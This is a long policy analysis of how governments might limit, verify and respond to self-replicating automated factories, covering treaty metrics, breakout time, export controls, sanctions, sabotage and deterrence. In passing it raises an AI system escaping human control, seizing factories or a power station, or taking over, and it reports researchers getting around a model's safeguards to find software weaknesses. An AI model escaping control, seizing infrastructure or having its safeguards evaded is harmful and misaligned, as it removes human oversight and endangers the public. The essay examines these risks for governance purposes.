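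Military aircraft between the world wars are probably a closer precedent than any of the four cases in the table. Governments wanted to limit bombers, but civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making them, and the United States ruled out direct limits because nobody could check where civilian production ended. Inspections could have helped, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused them because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. An automated factory might switch from tractors to tanks even faster, perhaps with new software and tools. Inspectors who could rule that out would learn a great deal about what the country could produce in a war.

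The same governments limited battleships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, and spies could easily count the hulls. Automated factories are also harder to hide than germs and gas. A seed with a million robots would need so much power and land that a programme like the Soviet one would be very hard to keep secret. A limit on the total size of a system should therefore be easier to check than a limit on what it makes.

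Acting early may also help. Lamberth and Scharre note that states can sometimes more easily ban weapons that their armed forces do not yet rely on, as they did with blinding lasers. No country relies on self-replicating factories today. But a country could automate its industry one job at a time and might pass an agreed limit without deciding to, much as the German bombers broke a rule that their government wanted to keep.

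Countries would have less time to restrain self-replicating factories than they had with battleships or CFCs, because the factories could multiply quickly. Illegal production of CFC-11 went unreported for about five years and slightly delayed the recovery of the ozone layer. An industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in the same time.

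## What an agreement could limit and how compliance could be checked

A treaty on self-replicating factories would have to limit something inspectors can measure. There are at least six candidates, and a treaty could combine several.

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors measure | What countries give up | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to run production | Test results, or the computing used in training | Much of the value of advanced AI | Copy the weights |
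| AI chips | Number, location and use | Some computing for every purpose | Hide chips, or use older ones |
| Robots or machine tools | Machines made and installed | Some cheap physical labour | Relabel machines, or make each do more |
| Factories without people | Staff at each plant | Savings on labour | Employ people who do nothing |
| Energy use or its growth | Power stations, fuel and heat | Growth of every kind | Move energy from homes to factories |
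| Weapons | Missiles, ships and drones | Little, for civilians | Keep civilian factories ready to switch |

### Choosing what to limit

Limiting the AI itself would address the whole danger, because factories without capable AI still need workers, but compliance would be very hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check independently. For instance, neutron readings could distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one. No instrument can measure whether an AI model can run a steelworks. Inspectors could test the model, but its developer could train it further the next day.

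Robots are easier to count, but governments would first have to agree on what a robot is. A limit on only humanoids would leave out driverless excavators. A limit on numbers would encourage manufacturers to make each robot stronger and faster, and owners could run their robots for three shifts a day instead of one.

It might be better to limit machine tools than robots. A hospital can use robots without owning a lathe, but a growing factory system needs many lathes. A limit on machine tools would therefore slow replication while preserving most of the benefits of robots. The main difficulty is that workshops all over the world already own machine tools, which last for decades and can make parts for more.

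A treaty could instead require one human supervisor for every 20 robots. Ten million supervisors could then oversee 200 million robots, and after that the number of robots could grow only as fast as the number of supervisors. But if the robots did not need supervision, a government could send the supervisors home at any time, and other countries would have almost no warning.

A limit on energy use would be the hardest to evade by redefining terms, since every mine, robot and data centre uses energy. It would also limit waste heat. Freezing energy use at its present level would be very unfair, because the average American uses about ten times as much as the average Indian. A limit on growth might be more acceptable. China's electricity generation grew by about 12% a year in the 2000s, and a limit at that rate would let poorer countries grow as fast while preventing total use from doubling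 in less than six years.

However, a small automated sector could grow very fast inside such a limit. Suppose it starts by using 0.1% of a country's electricity and doubles its use every year, while all other use stays constant. After eight years it would use about a quarter as much electricity as the whole country did at the start, but total consumption would not have grown by more than 12% in any year. A limit on energy growth is a useful backstop, but it would not constrain the sector until the sector was already large.

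Limiting only weapons would burden civilians the least. But if a country's industry can make a thousand missiles a week, a treaty that allows it a thousand missiles could become worthless within a week. A weapons-only agreement also wouldn't address an AI system that gained control of civilian factories. Even limits on nuclear warheads are hard to keep in place. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

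### What outsiders and inspectors could see

A seed with a million robots would need 3.1 gigawatts of power. Solar panels supplying that much would cover an area about the size of Malta, which any satellite operator could photograph. Nuclear, coal and gas plants take up less land, but they have cooling towers, fuel deliveries and power lines that can also be observed.

Putting the factories underground would not hide them, because they would still have to release their heat. A complex that released 3 gigawatts of heat into water, warming it by 10 °C, would need about 72 cubic metres of water per second, slightly more than the average flow of the Thames in London. Infrared cameras on satellites or aircraft could easily find that much warm water.

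Metal purchases can also reveal a large system. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about 800 million tonnes of copper, so a system with 1% of that stock would need 8 million tonnes for its next doubling, or about a third of the roughly 23 million tonnes mined each year. Buying that much would raise prices worldwide, and analysts would soon try to identify the buyer. A system with a ten-thousandth of the world's stock would need only 80,000 tonnes, which a government could buy without attracting much attention.

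Customs records are most useful while the system still imports chips, bearings and gears. The exporting and importing countries both record each shipment, so inspectors can check the two records for discrepancies. As the system makes more of its own parts, there are fewer shipments to compare. But inspectors also have reason to look more closely if a country's industry grows quickly while its imports of machine parts fall.

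A small seed is much harder to find. At the same rates, a seed with 10,000 robots would use about 31 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. It would need to double 6.6 times to reach a million robots, and for the first few doublings it would look like a modest industrial estate.

Visits would also help inspectors tell a plant in a replicating system from an ordinary automated plant, since the two may look exactly alike. Both contain robot arms, presses and very few people, but their products go to different places. Suppose two plants each make 100,000 robots a year. One sells nearly all of them to homes, shops and hospitals, while the other sends most of them to mines, foundries and robot plants. Inspectors could tell the plants apart by tracking the robots' serial numbers, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

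That would work reasonably well for a press or a lathe, which has few uses outside a factory. It would be less reliable for general-purpose robots, since an owner could install new software and move them from a hotel to a foundry. The inspectors would also have to see customer lists and production plans, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep secret.

### Breakout time

Even a perfectly observed limit is useful only if other countries have time to respond when somebody breaks it. Breakout time is the time a state needs to go from the permitted level of a capability to a dangerous one. The formula is the one for the delay from a smaller seed, with *c* as the permitted share of the dangerous level and *T* as the doubling time:

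breakout time = T × log₂(1/c)

A limit at 1% of the dangerous level leaves 6.6 doublings.

| Permitted share of dangerous level | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 13.3 years | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.1% | 19.9 years | 10.0 years | 3.3 years |

A doubling time of four months is the fast end of Binder's central estimate for better use of known methods. If engineers improved the machines that much, the 1% limit would give 2.2 years of warning instead of 6.6, even if every country kept to the treaty. To restore the 6.6 years, governments would have to lower the limit from a hundredth of the dangerous level to a millionth, because three times as many doublings would fit into the same period. If the dangerous level were an industrial base the size of America's, worth about $34 trillion,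 the limit would fall from $340 billion to $34 million. That would not buy any self-sufficient factory system, so the limit would in effect become a ban.

Governments also could not use all of the warning time. If inspectors took a year to notice a violation and governments took six months to agree on a response, 2.2 years of warning would leave about eight months to act.

The formula also assumes that the automated sector grows only by reinvesting its own output, but a government that broke the treaty openly could add output from its ordinary industry. Suppose the sector doubles every year through reinvestment and becomes dangerous when it is as large as the country's ordinary economy. A sector that starts at 1% of that size would take 6.6 years to become dangerous through reinvestment alone, but only 3.9 years if the government also invested 13% of national output in it. With the same government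 investment, a sector starting from nothing would take 4.1 years. The figures with government investment use the start-up formula from earlier, with three units of capital for each unit of yearly output.

For a country that already has capable AI and a large industry, a complete ban would therefore give only two or three months more warning than a 1% limit. A strict limit matters more against secret cheating, because no government could hide diverting 13% of its output. Against an open violation, it would be better to control something that ordinary industry cannot quickly provide, most obviously the AI and its chips.

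### Proposals for verified limits on AI

Several groups have worked out how governments might verify limits on advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments would build it in advance and later use it to impose a "Halt" until researchers were confident that development could safely resume.

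MIRI's team thinks the present course is likely to end in human extinction, so it is willing to accept major drawbacks. It acknowledges that a Halt would be difficult to arrange, would delay the benefits of AI and might require decades of research before it could end. It also argues, more modestly, that governments should be able to stop AI development if they ever decide to, whether or not they now share its fears.

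The team's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require governments to move AI chips to declared sites and accept continuous inspection there. Inspectors would measure power, heat and network traffic. If they could not be confident that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

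*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight limit the computing used to train a model. The MIRI draft sets the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ calculations, and two others set it a thousand times higher. The MIRI draft would also require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On Binder's central assumptions, a cluster that size could control only a few dozen robots.

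Chips get this attention because so few companies can make the best ones. Besides ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates advanced packaging, which joins the parts of an AI chip together, and that three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the site where it will run. A secret factory for such chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complicated, but that could change if less advanced chips became good enough.

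Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of these are probably doing ordinary work for small companies, but on Binder's central assumptions a million chips could run at least a million robots, enough for a whole seed.

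Satellites can find only the larger data centres. In one test, an automated classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100 chips and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Power records are little better for finding small sites, because millions of commercial customers use as much electricity as a container of chips.

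On the same assumptions, a 10-megawatt site could control about 25,000 robots. The owner of a million robots would need about 400 megawatts of computing. Dividing it among 400 sites of 1 megawatt each would be awkward and expensive, but a government might manage it.

The hidden chips would be less dangerous if inspectors tracked all new ones. The owner could run a fixed number of robots with the hidden stock, but the system could not keep doubling without more chips or better software. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that under a treaty on AI development, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began, if no new chips could escape the registry. Better software is a serious problem in both cases because it gradually lets the same hidden stock do more.

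These proposals also don't fully meet the needs of a treaty on factories, because they are mainly meant to stop companies from training more powerful AI, whereas a factory system needs computers to run AI that is already trained. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes, among many other tools, a way to modify chips so that they are useful only for running AI. That could help prevent someone from training a dangerous new model, but it would not slow a factory system. A limit on training would also come too late if the weights of an AI able to run production had already spread.

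Inspectors at a data centre would then have to distinguish AI that runs factories from AI used for other purposes. Network traffic might help, since a factory system would exchange data with machines day and night, while demand from office workers rises and falls. But an owner could mix the two kinds of work or put the chips inside the robots. Koopmanschap and Barten also exclude consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors from their analysis, and robots might well run on those.

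Chips are still probably the best place to start. They are the only important input that a few inspectors could track from the handful of plants that make them, and a registry of new chips would be useful whether governments later wanted to limit training, automated factories or weapons. The registry would become less useful as older chips became good enough for these uses, so it could not be the only safeguard for long.

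### Whether a ban would be futile, and when to pause

If, as Binder claims, some government would always allow these factories, a ban would be futile. Inspection weakens this argument because a country cheating in secret would have to keep its system small. After a few doublings, the heat, metal use and construction would reveal it. A system that never grew would provide little of the wealth or military power that made cheating attractive.

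Inspection is much less effective against a country that withdraws openly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that shared export controls on AI chips appear difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. Such a member could also stockpile chips and machine tools for years before leaving. Inspectors would give the other members some warning, perhaps several years or only months, and the outcome would then depend on how they used that time.

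A treaty that only had to hold for a few years would face these problems for less time, so its timing matters. In the second part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says a pause would be "much more impactful later on". He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI is automating AI research and can threaten nuclear deterrence or try to escape human control. He thinks having two years instead of two months for safety work then could make an enormous difference. He also expects more political support once AI's abilities are obvious, and worries that an early voluntary pause could make people less willing to pause again.

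A one-year pause would delay more growth if it came late, when output was doubling faster. It would delay a quarter of a doubling if output doubled every four years, but three doublings if output doubled every four months. A late pause would also be harder to keep, because a country would gain more by cheating. If rivals started with equal output, one that secretly continued for a year would have about 19% more than the others in the first case, but eight times as much in the second.

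By then there would also be more seeds, more untracked chips and perhaps more capable states. Governments could neither negotiate nor set up inspections in two months. Shulman's view is therefore a reason to delay the pause but not the preparation for it, and MIRI's Off Switch follows much the same order. For factories, modest early steps would include registering new AI chips and precision machine tools and agreeing on how to measure each country's energy use. These steps would be easier to accept because they would not stop anyone from building, but they would also be less valuable if governments never went further.

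### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Diplomacy on AI has not addressed any of these limits. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The quoted passages do not mention robots, factories or any limits.

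Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. By that standard, an AI system seizing a power station would probably count as an incident, but a government doubling its number of robot factories every year would not.

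Earlier that month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination and global cooperation. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures would limit robots or factories, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

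The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to share methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

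That agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The agreement also concerns only the use of weapons, so either government could keep it while building any number of automated arms factories.

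Further progress looks difficult. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Chinese account of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Chips are the easiest thing to inspect, but the two countries are also fighting over them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to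 build its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If that industry catches up, a chip registry will also require inspectors to have access to Chinese chip factories. China has little reason to allow that while the United States uses chip controls to keep its lead.

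## What could be done about a country that goes ahead

Suppose that most countries agree not to build self-replicating factories, and one country builds them anyway. What the others can do depends on how long they have before its output passes theirs. If they produce *R* times as much as the builder at the start and grow at 3% a year, while the builder grows at a rate *g*, it draws level after

time = ln(R) / (g − 0.03)

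The table gives the time in years. The last column assumes that the builder's first doubling takes four years and its second takes two, as they do for electricity output in Binder's model of the United States.

| Builder's output at the start | g = 0.35 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.6 after a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the others' | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| A hundredth of the others' | 14 | 8 | 12 |

The United States and China are the only countries that now produce more than a tenth as much as all other countries combined. The Netherlands and Saudi Arabia each produce roughly a hundredth as much.

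The danger could come sooner if the builder concentrated on weapons. Countries spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces. A builder that spent a quarter of its output on arms could match everyone else's military spending while its economy was still a tenth the size of theirs. At a growth rate of 0.6, it would reach that point four years before its economy was as large as theirs. A small population would not hold it back much because, as Binder points out, it would need no defence workers and ever fewer soldiers.

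The abstaining countries might also grow faster than 3% if they let AI direct human workers without letting machines replace them. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, through more productive workers, better-run firms and a move from office work to manual work. A tenfold gain would add about four years to the times in the table if the builder grew at 0.6, or about seven years if it grew at 0.35. It would add less if the builder's own industry gained in the same way.

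The other countries could also start building such factories. If the first builder began with a hundredth of their output, and they followed two years later and grew at the same rate, its output would reach about 3% of theirs and stay at that share. This threat is credible because carrying it out would make them richer. But it would also end the restraint they were trying to protect, so they have good reason to try other options first.

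### Refusing to sell

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before selling listed goods abroad, and the government refuses licences for certain buyers. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated such controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Its common lists covered arms, nuclear goods and civilian goods with military uses, and any member could veto an exception.

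CoCom's best-known failure involved machine tools. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. They could shape quieter submarine propellers, and the allies learned of the sale only after an employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it. A few such sales hardly matter when the buyer only wants propellers for some submarines, but they would matter much more if the machines could make other machine tools.

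CoCom could slow the Soviet Union because its members made most of the world's advanced computers and precision machinery. A similar group today would need China, which makes so many of the robots, magnets and batteries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, is also weaker because its members agree on lists of goods to control but each decides for itself what to license. China does not belong to it. The lists include very precise machine tools, including some that can move a cutter along five axes at once, but they cover only unusual robots, such as those built to withstand strong radiation. A country could buy most of the robots for a seed without buying any that are on the lists.

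American controls on AI chips show how hard it is to keep limits effective as technology changes. In October 2022 the United States blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It could also stop sales from Taiwan, because the rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limits. The government lowered the limits in 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. In 2025 the government first blocked the H20, then allowed it, and in December agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200.

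Chinese companies have kept fairly close to the leaders in AI. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules. Smugglers supply other chips, and in December 2025 American prosecutors described a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to control about 20,000 robots on Binder's central assumptions.

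The controls have still made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, and the country has no EUV machines. The record suggests that a determined industrial power can get good AI despite controls but may need many years to replace the chip industry that AI depends on. A smaller country would find both harder.

China has used the same method in the other direction. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Within weeks, Ford had to stop work at a Chicago car plant for lack of magnets. In October China announced much wider rules, which would have covered some foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. After a truce with the United States, it suspended them for a year.

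A coalition that cuts off a large builder may be cut off in return. Export controls also give their targets a reason to find other suppliers. After China held back rare earths from Japan in 2010, Japanese companies invested in an Australian mine and learned to use less of the scarcest metals. Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade, a modest improvement at ordinary industrial speeds. A builder with fast-growing industry and plenty of AI engineers might reduce its dependence sooner, and it could stockpile supplies beforehand.

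### Switching off the AI

Governments can cut off a rented AI model much faster than a supply of metal. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version called Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of such powers.

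The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, after what Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* describes as a national security review with the company.

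Researchers at Amazon had triggered the order by getting around Fable 5's safeguards and having it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic says that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Anthropic has an interest in stressing this because it is defending its product, but if it is right, foreigners lost very little that they could not get elsewhere.

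The 18-day episode, though unrelated to factories, shows that one government can stop the use of an AI model worldwide almost immediately. A country whose excavators and steelworks ran on a rented American model would be taking a great risk. It could avoid that risk by keeping a downloaded or stolen model on its own computers, even a somewhat worse one.

### Sanctions and exclusion from trade

Sanctions go further than export controls, because they can also stop a country from selling its goods, borrowing money or using foreign banks. They hurt the country building the factories for as long as it needs things from abroad. They might work well against a small country that imports its chips and machine tools, especially during the first slow years, when it would be buying a lot of both.

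Western sanctions on Russia since 2022 are the largest recent test of such measures against a big economy. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and blocked most sales of advanced machinery to the country. Russia's output fell by a little over 1% that year, then grew by about 4% in each of the next two, helped by heavy spending on the war. It sold its oil to India and China, and its arms factories bought Chinese machine tools. The sanctions raised Russia's costs, but they could not isolate it while economies as large as India and China kept trading with it.

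Total isolation would do much more damage. As an illustration, Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third. An economy growing at 0.6 per year would make up that loss in a little under two years, while ordinary economies growing at 3% would need 37 years. If the countries imposing the sanctions kept trading with each other, they would lose less than the builder, but they would recover much more slowly.

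A country building these factories could recover from sanctions only if it could make everything it needs, so other governments would have to impose them before it came close to that point. They would be acting while the danger was still only predicted and their own companies were earning money from the trade.

### Sabotage and attack

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would help Iraq make a nuclear bomb. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret, and after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors found that its weapons programme was far larger than it had been in 1981. The raid removed one route to a bomb, but it probably also made Iraq's leaders more determined to build one.

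Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and Iran replaced them within months.

Sabotage would do even less lasting damage to a factory system that keeps doubling. If the rest of the system can still work and grow after an attack, its owner is in the same position as a country that starts with a smaller seed. Destroying a ninth of a system that doubles every year, as at Natanz, would delay it by two months. Destroying half would delay it by one year, and destroying nine-tenths by 3.3 years. To keep a system that grows at 0.6 per year from growing, attackers would have to destroy 45% of it every year.

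Other countries would do much better to attack something the whole system needs, such as its data centres. Even a million robots would be useless without them until the builder replaced the computers, which could take years if it cannot make advanced chips and nobody will sell them. Sabotage and export controls therefore work much better together than separately. The builder's best defence is to spread its computers over many sites or put them inside the robots.

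### The threat of sabotage

A threat might make actual attacks unnecessary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeded. The attacks could begin with hacking and end with the destruction of data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Under MAIM, states threaten to deny a rival what it is trying to gain, rather than to punish it for attacking, as in nuclear deterrence.

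According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, such a scheme works only if rivals can watch for a certain level of progress and if stopping it there would prevent AI that is smarter than people. The institute's earlier agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, notes that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and thieves, yet open enough for rival governments to see what they are doing and sabotage them. Repeated sabotage might also stop working as each side repaired its weak points.

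AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether rivals could see enough of each other's progress for deterrence to work. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm, as DeepSeek's success partly did, and many separate laboratories may be pursuing one. A government that mistakes a new cloud-computing network for a race to superintelligence may attack for no reason, while one that misses a real breakthrough may have no second chance. Each side may also strike early because it expects the other to.

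Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that the threat may not deter anyone. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or refused and was attacked, so it might as well refuse. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, questions the premise that either the United States or China could get decisively ahead, because they are only months apart in AI.

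Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. They expect self-improving AI to take months or years to become superintelligent, which would give rivals time to act. These arguments make a stronger case that a rival could be slowed than that it could be stopped.

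Factories avoid some of these problems because they take years to multiply and a large system is visible from space. Inspectors can also count power stations, which makes a false alarm less likely. But bombing a country for building too many factories would be much harder to justify than bombing a secret laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they call using it to seek total dominance close to an act of war. A country making refrigerators and solar panels could credibly deny that it was seeking dominance, even if it could later make missiles.

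Nuclear weapons set a firmer limit on attacking a country that goes ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* focuses mainly on the United States and China, and either could respond to an attack on its data centres with nuclear missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that either would start a preventive war, and adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

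*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the logic of a nuclear first strike as a formula. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can fire, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack. If, for illustration, D is 1,000 and I is 10, a 90% chance of success makes the attack worthwhile for any prize above 122. With a 10% chance, the prize has to exceed 9,100. The paper argues that a race to AGI lacks this safeguard, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate.

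That might be true of a sudden breakthrough in software, but it applies poorly to an industrial build-out, because the other side's missiles would still work during the years the factories took to multiply. So the great powers could threaten a country that built such factories if it had no nuclear weapons, but they could hardly threaten each other. Countries that noticed this might want nuclear weapons before they started to build.

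*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States put less effort into stopping rivals and instead make itself more resilient and develop defences against weapons that use AI, whoever gets ahead. For self-replicating factories, this would mean preparing to live alongside a country that had built them. Such defences are useful even if every other measure fails, but they become harder to maintain as that country's industry grows.

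### One country or alliance outgrowing the rest

According to the many-countries argument, restraint fails because some country will always defect. The main reply is that a single state or alliance could get far enough ahead to make the others hold back. It could refuse them chips and AI, buy up the scarce equipment, and if necessary use force against weak opponents.

Being larger would not be enough if every economy grew at the same steady rate, because their shares of world output would stay the same. Forethought, in its paper on whether one country could outgrow the world, assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. It uses the equation

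Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Suppose that a leading alliance has 60% of world output, the others form a single trading bloc with 40%, and the leaders initially grow at 10% a year. Their share rises to 67% after five years, 86% after nine, and 98% shortly before the tenth. The equation then gives infinite output, so it cannot hold for long, but the gap opens well before that.

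The leaders can get ahead more simply if they build and everyone else abstains, because even steady growth is then enough. At a growth rate of 0.6 per year, an alliance that starts with half of world output reaches 90% of it in about four years, or in nearly eight if growth starts slowly.

The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks America alone might reach about 70% if AI raised its position as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. Besides being large enough, the leaders would have to accept lower output for a while as they gave up profitable trade, and stop others from copying their technology.

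The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the technology. Most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a great deal by directing German workers in German factories, and competition between them would push them to do it. The new robots would then be in Germany, and later generations would spread from there. Even if a government banned such work, a foreign buyer could take apart a single exported robot to see how it was made. Blocking all this would require close control over private companies, and Forethought is unsure whether any country would manage it.

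Members of an alliance might also worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks shared ideals or binding commitments could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop a breakaway group. Both answers are reasonable, but members would have to trust those ideals or commitments before giving up their other trading partners.

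The dangers are serious even if the plan works. Forethought warns that a small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI to run both the government and the economy. Such a group could block trade more easily than a democracy could, and would have more reason to want dominance. The leading country could also make a temporary lead permanent by taking over the resources of the solar system, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

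A company might try the same thing. Forethought considers a firm that acquires $1 trillion of self-replicating equipment when there is about $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. The firm would need nearly nine doublings to match that. It might finish before its rivals caught up in AI if each doubling took a month, but governments would have nearly nine years to stop it if each took a year.

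In its agenda, MIRI rates an American bid for dominance as having a high risk of war, loss of control of AI and a lasting bad regime, but a low risk of misuse by terrorists. MIRI favours a worldwide halt, so one would expect it to judge the alternatives harshly. But its concern about war is hard to dismiss. Other countries would have most reason to attack in the years before the leader becomes dominant, and Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that they would.

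Dominance would also restrain only the other countries. The leader's own factories would still release heat and could still fall under the control of an AI system. Someone worried mainly about an arms race among thirty states might accept these risks, but dominance would do very little to reduce the risk of AI takeover.

### Sharing the gains

A leading country could also offer other countries benefits in return for holding back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a bargain of this kind. Countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries that already have that technology promise to help them with it.

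With automated industry, the leaders could make generous payments that cost them only a small share of their output. Suppose they start with half of world output and grow a hundredfold, while the countries that abstain don't grow at all. Giving away 1% of the leaders' output would then double what the abstaining countries have. They would still have much less than the leaders, but most governments would find the offer hard to turn down.

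The kind of goods that the leading countries share matters as much as the amount. Houses, medicines and solar panels would be much safer to share than machine tools and general-purpose robots, which a country could use to start a self-replicating system of its own. India similarly used a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

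The abstaining countries would also have to believe that the gifts would continue and that the leaders would not turn on them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. After that, few governments would give up a powerful technology in exchange for a similar promise.

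*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats this fear as a cause of war. If foreign governments expect the United States to threaten their countries' survival with powerful AI, they may be tempted to attack first, so it matters whether America can convince them that it will hold back. Promises would probably not be enough. The leaders could give other governments part ownership of the factories, but the leaders could later confiscate it. They could instead leave the manufacture of some indispensable equipment, such as EUV machines, to countries that had agreed to abstain. Those countries could stop deliveries if the payments stopped, at least until the leaders learned to make the equipment themselves.
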